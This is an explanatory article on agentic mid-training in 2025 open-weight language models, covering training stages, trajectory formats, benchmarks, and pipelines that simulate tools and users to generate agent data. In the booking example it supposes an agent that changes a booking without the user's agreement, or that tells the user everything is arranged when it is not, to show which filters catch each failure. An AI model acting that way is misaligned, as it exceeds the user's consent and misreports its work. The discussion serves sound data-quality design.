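# Agentic mid-training on synthetic tool-use data in open-weight models of 2025

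## Training stages and the form of an agent trajectory

A large language model predicts the next token of a text, where a token is a word or part of one. The model becomes an agent when it is connected to tools such as a search engine, a command line or a weather service. It writes a request, receives the result as text, and continues until it has an answer. Agentic mid-training prepares a model for this work. It comes after general training on web pages, books and code, and before the model is trained to be an assistant. The developer trains the model on large numbers of records of agents using tools. Language models write most of these records and often invent the tools and users in them.

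The reports on GLM-4.5, from Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University, and Tongyi DeepResearch, from Alibaba, describe such a stage. Both are open-weight models of 2025, meaning that anyone can download their trained parameters. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 is well known for similar data, but its developers describe that data as part of a later stage, supervised fine-tuning.

The practice raises the questions of which agent behaviours come from this stage and which from later training, and how much readers can learn about this from developers' reports. The second question is difficult because, as *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (Walsh, Soldaini et al., 2025) points out, open weights are only the last product of a long pipeline. Developers keep most of the data and intermediate versions to themselves.

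### The stages

| Stage | What goes in | What training optimises | What comes out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | Trillions of tokens of web pages, books, papers and code | Prediction of the next token | A base model, which continues text |
| Mid-training | A narrower, selected mixture: code, mathematics, long documents, instructions, sometimes agent records | Usually still prediction of the next token | A base model with stronger special skills |
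| Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) | Selected example responses | Prediction of the example response | An assistant or agent that imitates the examples |
| Reinforcement learning (RL) | Tasks, the model's own attempts, a score for each attempt | The score | A model more likely to repeat what scored well |

Pre-training uses far more compute than mid-training. One example is OLMo 2, a model family from the Allen Institute for AI with public data and code. Walsh and colleagues report that pre-training took at least 90% of the base models' training compute and mid-training took 5 to 10%.

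A base model has been trained only to predict the next token, so it may continue a question with another question. A model that has been mid-trained on a large body of agent records still counts as a base model, because that training is also next-token prediction. A base model may therefore already be able to call tools, which matters when comparing it with its fine-tuned version to see what fine-tuning added.

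RL works differently from the other stages because the model's own fresh attempts supply the training text. The Kimi Team's report, *Kimi K2* (2025), gives a typical objective:

$$\text{loss}=\frac{d_1^2+d_2^2+\cdots+d_K^2}{K},\qquad d_i=(r_i-\bar r)-\tau\log\frac{p_{\text{new}}(y_i)}{p_{\text{old}}(y_i)}$$

Here the y's are K attempts at one task by the previous version of the model, each r is the score of an attempt, and r̄ is the mean score. The p's are the probabilities that the new and previous versions give to an attempt, and training averages this loss over many tasks. A squared term reaches zero when the new model has made an above-average attempt more probable, or a below-average one less probable, in proportion to how far its score is from the mean. A larger τ makes these shifts smaller. The formula does not require the model to match a recorded answer.

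Mid-training and SFT both train the model to predict recorded text. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (Liu, Neubig and Xiong, 2025) distinguishes them partly by the amount of data, with mid-training typically using more than fine-tuning and less than pre-training. But in one experiment in the NVIDIA study *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026), Singhal, Jennings and colleagues mid-trained a model on 100 billion tokens and then fine-tuned it on 100 billion more. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), on a coding model built from Kimi K2.5, even includes a short SFT phase in what it calls continued pretraining.

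### Annealing, mid-training, continued pre-training

The border between the end of pre-training and mid-training is a naming convention. Late in training, developers commonly lower the learning rate (the size of each update to the parameters) and switch to cleaner data, which many of them call annealing. *Kimi K2* and *Every FLOP Counts* (2025), the report on the Ling models, both put an annealing phase inside pre-training. Ling's annealing phase uses only curated data and lowers the learning rate by a factor of ten thousand. Walsh and colleagues call the same stage the annealing phase of pre-training in their abstract and mid-training in the body of the paper. *ReMiT* (2026) treats "annealing" and "mid-training" as synonyms. In *K2-Horizon* (2026), which concerns a model family unrelated to Moonshot's despite the name, pre-training ends at the peak learning rate. Mid-training then lowers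 the rate, extends the context from 8,000 to 512,000 tokens, and adds agent trajectories.

Mid-training has no authoritative definition. According to *OctoThinker* (2025), the term reportedly first appeared in an OpenAI job description in mid-2024. In *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* (2025), Tu, Zhang and colleagues found developers using it for quite different things, such as adding languages and long documents in one model and a controlled change of data in another. In *GLM-4.5* (2025), the model's developers give an explicit criterion, calling their later stages mid-training because these use medium-sized, domain-specific datasets that include instruction data.

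Liu and colleagues reserve the term "continued pre-training" for a full switch to specialised data, whereas mid-training keeps some general text in the mixture. Tu and colleagues make a similar distinction and warn that a full switch can make a model lose its general abilities. By this definition, the "Agentic Continual Pre-training" in Alibaba's *Tongyi DeepResearch Technical Report* (2025) is mid-training, because it includes a small share of general data throughout. The report uses both terms for this stage.

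So a stage's label is poor evidence of what data it contained, which readers can confirm only from a list of that data. A model may have gone through something very like mid-training even if its report has no section on it, and an annealing phase may or may not have included agent records.

### One trajectory, from request to answer

A trajectory is the ordered record of one agent task. *GLM-4.5* gives a short example about the weather. It opens with a system prompt, the standing text that precedes any request, which lists the available tools and specifies how to write a call. The only tool here is a function named get_weather, which takes a city and an optional date. After that comes a line telling the model that it is a helpful assistant. The user then says that today is June 26, 2024, and asks about tomorrow's weather in Beijing and Shanghai.

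The model then writes in its reasoning that it must call the function once for each city. Next it writes a message saying that it will do so, followed by two calls, each with a city name and the date 2024-06-27. The tool responses report 26°C and sun in Beijing, and 29°C and overcast skies in Shanghai. The final answer would give the user both forecasts in a sentence.

For training, all of this becomes one long sequence of tokens. Only special marker tokens separate the user's text from the model's or the tool's, and they also show where the system prompt ends and where each tool call opens and closes. The details vary by developer. In Kimi K2's format, each call carries an identifier made of the tool's name and a running number. The tool's response repeats the identifier, so the model can make several calls at once and each result can still be matched to its call. GLM-4.5's format wraps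 each argument in a pair of tags, which lets the model pass code without changing it. The more common JSON notation puts arguments inside quotation marks, so the model must add an escape character before many of the code's symbols.

The *Tongyi DeepResearch Technical Report* writes the same structure in general form, as a sequence of thoughts, actions and observations:

$$H_T=(\text{thought}_0,\ \text{action}_0,\ \text{observation}_0,\ \ldots,\ \text{thought}_T,\ \text{action}_T)$$

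At each step, the model produces a thought and an action from everything that came before. An observation is a tool response, and the last action is the final answer. Long tasks can outgrow the context window, the amount of text that a model can take in at once. For these tasks, Alibaba's team has a second setup in which the model works from the question, a running summary and the latest exchange, so a long task doesn't have to produce one continuous sequence.

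Ordinary web text contains very few records of this kind. Singhal and colleagues report almost no agent interactions in typical pre-training corpora, including NVIDIA's own, and *Kimi K2* calls planning and tool use rare in natural data. People usually publish the finished article or merged code change without the searches, failed commands and second thoughts that led to it. The closest natural substitutes are incomplete, because commit histories omit the reasons for the edits and build logs omit the decisions that followed the machine's response. Length is another obstacle, since developers usually pre-train on sequences of 4,000 to 8,000 tokens and an agent's work on a software repository can be many times longer. These problems explain the interest in having models write the records.

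### What imitation can teach

During mid-training the model learns from these records in the same way as it learned from web pages. Following AI Engineer's *Pretraining and midtraining*, one can write the loss, the quantity that training pushes down, as an average over the scored tokens:

$$\text{loss}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i\in S}\left[-\log P_\theta(\text{token}_i\mid\text{token}_1,\ldots,\text{token}_{i-1})\right]$$

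The model, with parameters θ, assigns each recorded token a probability given the recorded tokens before it. S is the set of the n positions that count towards the loss. In agent records, developers may leave tool responses out of S, which is known as loss masking. A token adds about 0.1 to the sum if the model gave it a probability of 0.9, and about 2.3 if the probability was 0.1.

The formula treats all scored tokens alike. Training makes each one more probable in its context, so imitation can teach both a format and a choice of action without a separate mechanism for decisions. In the weather record, the tags around an argument are only format, while "get_weather" selects a tool. The "27" in the date has to be calculated, since the user said only "tomorrow". The marker that opens the first call appears where the model could have made up a forecast instead, so a model that learns to predict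 that marker learns to look things up in this kind of situation.

Training on a trajectory also teaches the model any errors in it. In GLM-4.5's printed example, the weather function requires the city name in Chinese, but the calls give it in English. If that example were a training record, the model would learn this mistake.

Format is presumably easier to learn than decision-making, because the same tags recur in every record while the right choice depends on the case. A low average loss could therefore hide poor decisions. Singhal and colleagues found something similar when they looked for a quick way to evaluate base models. Of the measures they tried on agent records, the one that best tracked later results scored only the decisive turns, and even that was too unreliable to guide their choices. Software can also enforce the format without any learning. Once Kimi K2 opens a tool call,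 a module blocks any token that would break the template or the tool's declared argument types, but it cannot check whether the call was a good choice.

Imitation also gives the model no practice in recovering from its own mistakes unless the records happen to contain similar ones, because the model makes each prediction from the recorded text rather than from its own earlier output. Alibaba's team makes a related design argument, without measuring the effect, that copying demonstrations in SFT tends to produce mimicry without exploration, and gives this as the reason for adding RL.

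### Harnesses and benchmarks

A model only writes text, and software called a harness, or scaffold, turns that text into action. The harness supplies the system prompt and tool definitions, stops the model once it has written a complete tool call, runs the call, adds the result to the context and lets the model continue. OpenHands, SWE-agent, Claude Code and Codex are common harnesses for programming. Each has its own instructions and tools, which become part of the trajectories recorded in it, so a model trained on trajectories from a single harness is exposed to only one set of instructions and tools.

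Four benchmarks recur in the evidence on agentic training.

- SWE-bench Verified gives an agent a code repository and a description of a problem, and then runs unit tests on the changed code. Its 500 tasks, which software developers screened by hand according to OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified*, come from resolved GitHub issues in 12 Python repositories, and the agent does not get to see the tests.
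- Terminal-Bench sets tasks for the agent to carry out in a command-line terminal.
- BrowseComp tests web-browsing agents on questions whose answers they have to search for.
- tau-bench puts the agent in customer service for an airline or a shop, where it must use tools while talking to a user played by a language model. Its successor, tau2-bench, adds telephone support and gives the simulated user tools as well.

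SWE-bench Verified scores warrant particular caution. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* explains that results increasingly reflected how much of the benchmark had appeared in a model's training data. Mid-training mixtures rich in GitHub issues and code changes increase the risk of this overlap unless developers filter them. Testers also don't all run the same set of tasks. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* evaluation, for example, uses 484 of them.

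Results are usually reported as pass@1, the share of tasks the agent solves in one attempt, or pass@k, the share it solves at least once in k attempts. If training raises pass@1 but not pass@k, the agent has become more reliable on tasks it could already solve, without solving new ones. Scores also depend on the harness. With the same weights, Kimi K2 solved 25% of Terminal-Bench tasks in the benchmark's default harness and 30% in Moonshot's own.

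## What Kimi K2, GLM-4.5 and Qwen-based models report

How much developers wrote about their agent data is a poor guide to where in training they used it. Moonshot's Kimi K2 report describes tool-use data for supervised fine-tuning in about two pages, while Zhipu's developers wrote one sentence about the agent trajectories in GLM-4.5's mid-training.

### Kimi K2

Kimi K2 has about a trillion parameters and uses 32 billion of them for each token. *Kimi K2* reports pre-training on 15.5 trillion tokens from four domains: web text, code, mathematics and knowledge. The Kimi Team doesn't give each domain's share, and for most of the data processing it refers readers to its methods for an earlier model, Kimi K1.5.

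Some of K2's pre-training text is synthetic, but the team's description of how it was made doesn't involve tools or multi-step tasks. Language models rewrote knowledge-rich texts in varied styles and turned mathematical documents into something like study notes, so that K2 could learn more from a limited supply of good text. In a test on an early version of K2, ten passes over the original texts gave 23.8% on SimpleQA, a benchmark of short factual questions, while one pass over ten rewritten versions gave 28.9%.

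It is less clear whether the end of training included agent records. The team trained on 10 trillion tokens at a constant learning rate, then lowered the rate to a tenth over the next 5.5 trillion. An annealing phase followed, with 400 billion tokens in sequences of 4,000 and then 60 billion in sequences of 32,000. Since the first two figures already add up to 15.5 trillion, these 460 billion tokens seem to be extra, adding about 3%. The team doesn't say what they contained.

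A short exchange like the weather request fits easily into Kimi K2's 4,000-token training sequences, but long trajectories could have entered whole only in the last 60 billion tokens, and only if they were no longer than 32,000 tokens each. GLM-4.5 and Tongyi DeepResearch both trained on agent data in sequences of up to 128,000 tokens. Kimi K2's team extended its context window to 128,000 tokens with YaRN, a method for stretching the range of positions a model can handle, and mentions no training data for that step.

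The Kimi K2 report describes the tool-use data in its section on supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Moonshot had language models play the users and a simulator generate the tools' responses, with real code execution for some programming tasks. The team says its simulation pipeline produced "tens of thousands" of training examples and that the data improved tool use "when used for supervised fine-tuning". That would be a small amount for a mid-training stage. Even 100,000 examples that each filled a 128,000-token window would total about 13 billion tokens, whereas Alibaba's researchers used 300 billion tokens in the corresponding stages of their AgentFounder model.

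The Kimi Team doesn't say whether Kimi K2 saw agent data before SFT, so the model is not a documented case of training either with or without agentic mid-training.

Moonshot's launch post, *Kimi K2*, is vaguer about which training stage uses the synthetic data. It calls pre-training the crucial foundation for agentic intelligence, but the sentences that follow discuss the shortage of human text and the value of learning more from each token, not agent data. Moonshot credits the model's agentic skills to data synthesis and RL. It presents the synthetic data as a basis for RL and for rejection sampling, in which developers generate many attempts and keep only those that pass a check. The post doesn't mention SFT. Breunig's *How Kimi K2 Became One of the Best Tool-Using Models* draws on the technical report instead and correctly places the data in the fine-tuning phase of post-training.

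Moonshot later added a notice to the launch post about updated weights with better agentic coding and a 256,000-token context window. It doesn't attribute the improvement to any stage of training. The name "Kimi K2" covers more than one set of weights, and the training stages described in the technical report may not fully explain how the newer ones behave.

### GLM-4.5

GLM-4.5 has 355 billion parameters and, like Kimi K2, uses 32 billion of them for each token. Its developers report training it on 23 trillion tokens before post-training. They began with general documents, mostly web pages, then shifted the mixture towards source code and web pages on coding, mathematics and science. Both of these pre-training stages used sequences of 4,000 tokens, and mid-training followed in three parts.

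- For repository-level code training, the developers joined files from the same repository so that the model could learn how they depend on one another. They added GitHub issues, commits and pull requests (proposed changes to a repository), which a model had filtered, and lengthened the sequences to 32,000 tokens.
- For synthetic reasoning, they collected questions and answers from web pages and books, and had a reasoning model write out the steps in between. The subjects were mathematics, science and competitive programming.
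- For long-context and agent training, they lengthened the sequences to 128,000 tokens and used more of the long documents from the pre-training corpus.

Agent data enters in the long-context part of mid-training. *GLM-4.5* describes it in a single sentence: "Large-scale synthetic agent trajectories are also incorporated at this stage." This establishes that the model saw synthetic trajectories before SFT, but it doesn't quantify "large-scale" or identify the teacher model, the tools or the tasks.

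The repository data is similar to agent data, but it contains only the problem and the finished change, and people produced it in the course of their work. A stage using only this data would not count as agentic mid-training in the sense used here.

The SFT section of the GLM-4.5 report describes how Zhipu made agent trajectories. The developers collected agent frameworks and real tools, had language models invent and simulate more tools, generated tasks for them, recorded the trajectories and filtered the results. The procedure resembles Moonshot's. Zhipu's developers may have made the agent trajectories used in mid-training the same way, but they don't say so.

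GLM-4.5's developers also used agent data after mid-training. They first trained specialised versions of the model in basic tool use on a small SFT set, then applied RL to them. They then used the outputs of these specialised models in a larger SFT stage with millions of samples, some of them agentic tasks.

### The Qwen team's releases of 2025

"Qwen-based" covers two groups of models, both from Alibaba. The first is the Qwen team's own general and coding models. The second comes from Tongyi Lab, where researchers further trained a released Qwen3 base model on agent data. That further training is not evidence of how the Qwen team trained its own models.

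The Qwen team's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes pre-training on 36 trillion tokens. More than 30 trillion of them were general text in sequences of 4,096 tokens. The team then trained on about 5 trillion higher-quality tokens, with more science, coding, reasoning and synthetic data, and lowered the learning rate faster. The last few hundred billion tokens came in sequences of 32,768, and texts longer than 16,384 tokens made up three-quarters of that corpus.

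Earlier Qwen models generated trillions of the tokens in Qwen3's pre-training corpus. The team's list of this synthetic data includes textbooks, question-answer pairs, instructions and code snippets, but not agent trajectories. The Qwen team calls all the training that produced the base models pre-training, though other developers might well have called the later stages mid-training. Because the corpus included synthetic instructions, a Qwen3 base model had seen more than ordinary web text before Tongyi Lab began to work with it.

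Alibaba trained its 2025 coding model, Qwen3-Coder, on 7.5 trillion tokens of text, 70% of it code, according to The Decoder's *Qwen3-Coder is Alibaba's most agentic coding model to date*. It used the older Qwen2.5-Coder to clean and rewrite this text. Alibaba then taught the model to use tools through reinforcement learning on long tasks, on a system that could run 20,000 environments at once.

The software developer Simon Willison quotes the Qwen team's announcement of Qwen3-Coder, which assigns "long-horizon RL (Agent RL)" to the post-training phase. In his summary, Willison refers to generating synthetic data, which turns a passage about RL into a claim about training data. Like Moonshot with Kimi K2, Alibaba documents agent training for Qwen3-Coder in post-training.

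### AgentFounder and Tongyi DeepResearch

Tongyi Lab did the agentic mid-training that people associate with Qwen in 2025. Its AgentFounder and Tongyi DeepResearch models started from Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base, which has 30.5 billion parameters and uses 3.3 billion of them for each token. Both are deep research agents, which search the web over many steps to answer a hard question.

Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built AgentFounder by adding a stage they call Agentic Continual Pre-training between the Qwen team's pre-training and their own SFT. They first trained on about 200 billion tokens of agent data and reasoning texts in 32,000-token sequences to familiarize the model with patterns of tool calls and chains of reasoning. They then trained on 100 billion tokens of more carefully selected agent data in 128,000-token sequences to teach it longer plans and choices among more actions. Together,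 these steps used about 300 billion tokens, less than 1% of the 36 trillion used to train the base model.

These figures are unusually clear for 2025, but not all of the 300 billion tokens are trajectories. Much of the first stage's 200 billion tokens consists of a question, an analysis and a proposed first tool call, with no tool response. That stage also includes the reasoning texts, and Su and colleagues don't report how many tokens each type accounts for.

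They added the stage because, they argue, a general base model has little tendency to act as an agent. Post-training (SFT and RL) must then teach it to plan and use tools while also fitting it to expert demonstrations, and they say these aims conflict. If the base model already has the basic behaviours, post-training only has to refine them. The Tongyi DeepResearch team gives the same justification.

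Comparing finished models can't settle whether this is right. Moonshot reports 65.8% on SWE-bench Verified for Kimi K2, whose documented agent data begins with SFT. Zhipu reports 64.2% for GLM-4.5, which was trained on agent trajectories earlier. These similar scores don't show that earlier exposure made little difference, because Kimi K2 has about three times as many parameters as GLM-4.5, and Kimi K2's annealing data, whose contents are unknown, may have included agent data. A fair test would use one base model and vary only the stage at which agent data is introduced.

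Su and colleagues say they are the first to apply this kind of training to deep research agents specifically, and they acknowledge in a footnote that GLM-4.5 had used synthetic agent trajectories in mid-training. The footnote is useful corroboration because researchers at a competing company read Zhipu's one sentence in the same way.

The *Tongyi DeepResearch Technical Report* adopts the two-stage method, citing Su and colleagues. Sequences again grow from 32,000 to 128,000 tokens. In the 128,000-token stage, the team added many agent records that were 64,000 to 128,000 tokens long. It also added records of general function calling (structured requests to software tools) from simulated environments, each of which works like a database that the agent can read and change.

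The DeepResearch team doesn't give a token count for this stage. AgentFounder's count is 300 billion, and its base model, method and sequence lengths are the same. But the DeepResearch team doesn't say that it used the same corpus or the same amount of data, so the 300 billion figure is known to apply only to AgentFounder.

### How the stage grew in 2026

Zhipu enlarged mid-training for GLM-5, the successor to GLM-4.5. *GLM-5* (2026) reports mid-training on 1 trillion tokens at a sequence length of 32,000, then 500 billion at 128,000 and 50 billion at 200,000, together about 5% of the 28.5 trillion tokens used to train the base model. The later stages had a higher share of long documents and synthetic agent trajectories but were smaller, so the total amount of agent data could be anywhere from modest to very large.

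Most of the detail again concerns other material. The developers collected around 10 million pairs of GitHub issues and pull requests, which came to about 160 billion distinct tokens after filtering. They also describe how they selected long books and papers and built synthetic tests of long-range recall. The introduction presents long-context agentic data as the focus of mid-training, but the section on that stage mentions the trajectories in only half a sentence. After mid-training, the developers trained on another 20 billion tokens to adapt the model to an attention mechanism that uses less compute. They based the data for this step on the mid-training data, so it may have included more agent records.

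The Qwen team moved agent data to an earlier training stage in its coding models. Qwen3-Coder-Next has 80 billion parameters and uses 3 billion for each token. The *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) describes mid-training on trillions of tokens, in sequences of up to 262,144 tokens. The data included records of agents solving programming tasks. Some tasks came from real pull requests. The team created others by using models and rules to insert bugs into working code, which produced about 800,000 tasks in more than nine programming languages.

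The teacher model, the 480-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-Coder, ran in six harnesses, including SWE-agent, OpenHands and Claude Code. The team discarded runs that failed, did not finish properly or contained malformed tool calls. Alibaba had taught Qwen3-Coder to use tools through RL, so the text its successor imitated in mid-training showed behaviour that Qwen3-Coder had learned from scored attempts.

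Agent trajectories were a minor part of the mixture. The team wanted only enough synthetic data to make the model reliable on common tasks, because it expected larger amounts to narrow the model's responses and make it harder to adapt in fine-tuning. Most of the training text was natural, including about 600 billion tokens of repository code. The "trillions of tokens" figure covers the whole mixture, and the team doesn't report how many of those tokens came from agent trajectories.

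The developers of GLM-5 and Qwen3-Coder-Next describe trajectories as one of several ingredients in their mid-training data. This is easy to miss in second-hand summaries. Singhal and colleagues, for example, list Qwen3-Coder-Next, GLM-5, Kimi-Dev and Composer 2 as coding models with a mid-training stage of "hundreds of billions of tokens of agentic, long-context data", which could be read as meaning that all those tokens were trajectories.

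Kimi K2 is not on the list, though two entries could be confused with it. Kimi-Dev is a different model, and Composer 2 is Cursor's. According to the *Composer 2 Technical Report*, Cursor continued pre-training the later Kimi K2.5 on data that was mostly code. It used most of the compute on sequences of 32,000 tokens, then extended them to 256,000, to prepare the model for RL on agent tasks. Cursor did this training, so it isn't evidence of how Moonshot trained its models.

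Moonshot's later publications don't change this account of Kimi K2. The abstract of *Kimi K2.5* (2026) highlights joint pre-training on text and images, followed by SFT and RL, and presents a framework in which the model splits a task among agents working in parallel. It doesn't place agent trajectories before SFT. The announcement of a still newer model, *Kimi K3*, leaves training details to a separate technical report.

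Some developers now report the share of agent data directly. *No Second Run* (2026) describes a model with 30 billion parameters whose training ended with about 200 billion tokens in sequences of 262,144. Agentic data made up 15% of this last stage, or roughly 30 billion tokens, which is about 0.25% of the whole run. Su and colleagues report ten times as much, 300 billion tokens, but their total also includes reasoning texts.

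*K2-Horizon* reports a total of 1.17 trillion tokens in 106 million documents and trajectories. This figure is less useful for measuring mid-training because it also includes post-training; the developers chose not to draw a firm line between the two.

### Stage by stage

The table shows where in training each developer placed agent data. Token counts cover all the text in a stage, of which agent data may be only a part. Quoted words are the developers' own.

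| Model | Where the developers place agent data | Stated tokens | Wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 | SFT and RL; they neither claim nor rule out earlier use | 15.5T in pre-training; late phases of 400B at 4K and 60B at 32K, contents not given | "tens of thousands" of training examples |
| GLM-4.5 | Last part of mid-training, at 128K; again in post-training | 23T for pre-training and mid-training together | "Large-scale synthetic agent trajectories" |
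| Qwen3 | No agent trajectories named in pre-training | 36T in pre-training | "textbooks, question-answering, instructions, and code snippets" |
| Qwen3-Coder | RL in post-training | 7.5T of training text, 70% code | "long-horizon RL (Agent RL)" |
| AgentFounder | Two stages between pre-training and SFT; again in SFT | About 200B at 32K, then 100B at 128K | "Agentic Continual Pre-training" |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | Two mid-training stages, at 32K and 128K; again in post-training | No count in the account of these stages | "agentic mid-training" |
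| GLM-5 | Mid-training, with more in the later stages; again in post-training | 1T at 32K, 500B at 128K, 50B at 200K | "synthetic agent trajectories are up-sampled" |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | Mid-training, at up to 262K; again in post-training | "trillions of tokens", about 600B of them repository code | "multi-turn agentic coding" |

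## Generating trajectories with simulated tools and users

*Kimi K2* gives the most detailed account from 2025 of generating agent trajectories in bulk. Moonshot used these trajectories for supervised fine-tuning, but mid-training needs the same kind of record, and the method isn't specific to fine-tuning. Language models perform almost every step, from inventing the tools to grading the results.

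Developers simulate tools because real ones are awkward to use at this scale. Moonshot's team cites cost, complexity, privacy and limited access. *SynthTools* (Castellani, Ye and colleagues, 2025) also cites API keys, usage quotas and interfaces that keep changing. Its pipeline, from Columbia University and the company Oumi, is similar to Moonshot's but more open, and the paper reports how often the simulation goes wrong.

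### Kimi K2's pipeline

Moonshot first built a collection of tool descriptions. It fetched more than 3,000 from GitHub repositories, all for tools that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a shared standard that lets a service list its functions for an agent and accept calls to them. Language models wrote over 20,000 more. They started from broad categories such as financial trading, software applications and robot control, identified narrower fields within each, and then wrote tools for those fields.

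Working from the general to the specific helps avoid trivial tools. When Castellani and colleagues asked a model for tools directly, it often produced ones like "docs.delete". Their stepwise method started with financial trading, narrowed to options strategies and then to calculating implied volatility, and ended with a Black-Scholes calculator that has typed inputs and its own error messages.

Next, Moonshot generated thousands of agents, each consisting of a system prompt and a set of tools from the collection. It gave every agent tasks ranging from simple to complex. Each task had a rubric listing the criteria for success, the expected pattern of tool use and what to check along the way.

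The team recorded trajectories of the agent interacting with a simulated user and a tool simulator. A language model played the user, with a particular way of talking and set of preferences. The tool simulator responded to the agent's calls and kept track of state, so an early call could affect the result of a later one. It also added some randomness, including partial failures and unusual cases. Another language model then judged each trajectory against the rubric, and the team kept only the successful ones.

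The pipeline seems to have used only the descriptions of the real tools, because the team's diagram shows the agent's calls going to the simulator. Coding was the main exception. The team acknowledges that simulation has limited fidelity, so for programming tasks it ran real code in sandboxes (isolated computing environments) and used software test results as feedback. In describing the pipeline, the team doesn't say what share of trajectories came from sandboxes, what share the judge rejected, or which models played the user, the simulator and the judge.

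### GLM-4.5's version

*GLM-4.5* outlines Zhipu's four-step pipeline, which also produced fine-tuning data. The pipeline differs from Moonshot's mainly in how the developers wrote tasks and judged the results.

The tasks draw on agent frameworks (ready-made software for building agents) and individual tools. For a mature framework, a language model identifies what the framework can do and writes tasks that suit those capabilities. For individual tools, the developers first choose a representative subset, and a model then writes tasks around it.

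Zhipu has existing language models attempt the tasks. For multi-step tasks, it adds a simulated user, which turns a single request into a conversation. Several judge agents then assess whether the task is complete, whereas Moonshot describes one. Both companies keep only successful trajectories. Zhipu doesn't give the number of tools, tasks or trajectories, so the two pipelines can't be compared by size.

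### Invented and computed tool responses

A tool description tells the agent how to make a call, but something still has to produce the response. A language model can read the description, the call and the history, and write a response that looks right. Alternatively, a program can store the state of the simulated world and compute the response from it. In symbols:

$$\text{language model:}\quad o_t\sim P_\phi(\,\cdot\mid\text{tool description},\ \text{history},\ \text{call}_t)$$

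$$\text{program:}\quad (o_t,\ D_{t+1})=f(\text{call}_t,\ D_t)$$

Here o is the tool response, φ the parameters of the simulating model, and D the stored data. The language model samples its response, so the same call can give different results. It also infers the current state from text, which it may misread. The program always gives the same response to the same call and data, and it saves changes such as the sale of a seat. Moonshot's team says that its simulator maintains state but doesn't explain how, so the simulator may combine the two methods.

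*Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents* (2026) draws the same distinction, between "programmatic generators" and "generative world models". It defines an environment as a set of executable rules and argues that agents need more environments, as well as more trajectories, to cope with unfamiliar rules. By this definition, the number of tool descriptions is a weak measure of variety, since a thousand tools could follow much the same rules.

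In *Towards General Agentic Intelligence via Environment Scaling*, Fang, Cai and colleagues at Alibaba's Tongyi Lab (2025) show how to generate simulated tools automatically. They treat every tool as an operation that either reads from a database or writes to it. Starting with more than 30,000 tool descriptions, they linked tools with similar parameters, because the similarity suggests that an agent might use them together. A clustering algorithm then split the resulting network into over 1,000 domains. For each domain, they generated a database structure from the tools' parameters and wrote the tools as Python code that operates on the database.

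To create a task, they fill the database with initial data and follow a random path through the linked tools, running a real call at each step. This gives them a correct sequence of calls and a correct final state before any agent attempts the task. They turn the sequence into an overall goal for a simulated user, who talks to the agent until the user considers the task complete.

Fang and colleagues then discard malformed and highly repetitive trajectories. They filter the rest by comparing the final database with the correct one, which avoids using a model to judge whether the agent succeeded. This comparison can't detect failure on tasks that only look things up, because the database never changes. For those tasks, they require the agent's calls and arguments to match the correct sequence exactly.

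The *Tongyi DeepResearch Technical Report* cites this work, and the team uses the same design for the function-calling records in its mid-training data. This is the clearest 2025 case of training a model on simulated tool responses before SFT. The report doesn't say whether the team used the same domains or filters. Fang and colleagues used their trajectories to fine-tune Qwen3 models that had already been post-trained.

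Castellani and colleagues point out that computing tool responses with programs makes them predictable but limits how complex the tools can be, whereas a language model can imitate tools that would be hard to program. A tool that sells train seats takes a few lines of code, but one that reviews contracts would need a language model or a great deal of programming.

A program that simulates a tool can be consistent and still behave differently from the real service. The Tongyi DeepResearch team describes its simulated environments as stable, fast and cheap, but with limited coverage and a "notable sim-to-real gap". For mid-training, it therefore mainly used simulated environments and ones that return no tool response, and it left real environments for the end of post-training.

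### An invented booking task

In an invented example, a simulated user wants two seats on the 09:10 train to York and will spend no more than £40. The rubric requires the agent to book two seats on one train within the budget and to get the user's agreement before changing the departure time.

The agent searches for trains and gets two results, which list times and prices but not how many seats are left. It tries to book two seats on the 09:10, but the tool returns an error because only one is left. The agent explains this to the user and suggests the 10:05. The user agrees, and the second booking succeeds. The agent confirms the new time and the total price.

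| Stored state | Before | After the failed call | After the second booking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 09:10 train, £18 a seat | 1 seat left | 1 seat left | 1 seat left |
| 10:05 train, £16 a seat | 6 seats left | 6 seats left | 4 seats left |
| Bookings | None | None | 2 seats on the 10:05, £32 |

The judge passes the trajectory because the booking meets the rubric, the user agreed to the change, and the agent's final message matches the stored booking. The failed call doesn't count against the agent, which couldn't have known how many seats were left.

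Records like this give the model examples of recovering from failure. Fang and colleagues keep trajectories with failed calls if the agent still reaches the goal, and they expect this to make the model more robust. This probably applies mostly to tasks that change the database, because an extra failed call on a lookup task would break the exact match.

The judge and the database comparison would catch different mistakes. If the agent had booked the 10:05 without asking, the final database would be identical, so the comparison would pass the trajectory, while a judge with this rubric should reject it. A judge that read only the conversation might miss the failure if the agent had asked but never made the second booking, and then told the user that everything was arranged. The database comparison would catch it.

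### SynthTools and K2-Horizon

Castellani and colleagues released a dataset of 73,883 tools, along with 79,925 tasks. The tools are grouped into 6,800 environments of about 10 to 14 related tools each. They have no working code behind them, so a language model responds to the calls. To limit the model's errors, ordinary code first checks that the tool exists and that the call includes the required parameters in the right types. The model then checks whether the values make sense together and fit a written record of the current state. If they do, it writes the response; otherwise, it returns an error.

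The pipeline builds each task one call at a time. A model writes a small task and its correct call, an agent attempts it in the simulator, and the pipeline updates the state before the next one. The pipeline then combines the steps into one longer request. In one example, a customer returns two items with defective screens, and the agent has to make eight calls, including ones to check the return policy, restock the items and issue the refund. By the end, the warehouse's recorded stock has gone from zero to two.

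K2-Horizon comes from the Institute of Foundation Models at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, not Moonshot. Its developers use both computed and invented tool responses. For computed responses, a model designs a database for a domain such as flight booking, and writes Python tools to operate on it and a program that checks whether the agent has completed the task. This program must accept the database after a correct solution and reject it in its initial state, which rules out a checker that passes everything.

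To create invented tools, which *K2-Horizon* calls "virtual tools", the developers started with real services from a public registry of MCP servers. They tested the services' tools with realistic inputs and kept those that returned real data. They then matched the tools to tasks from O\*NET, a database of occupations, and had a model write workplace requests that needed several tools.

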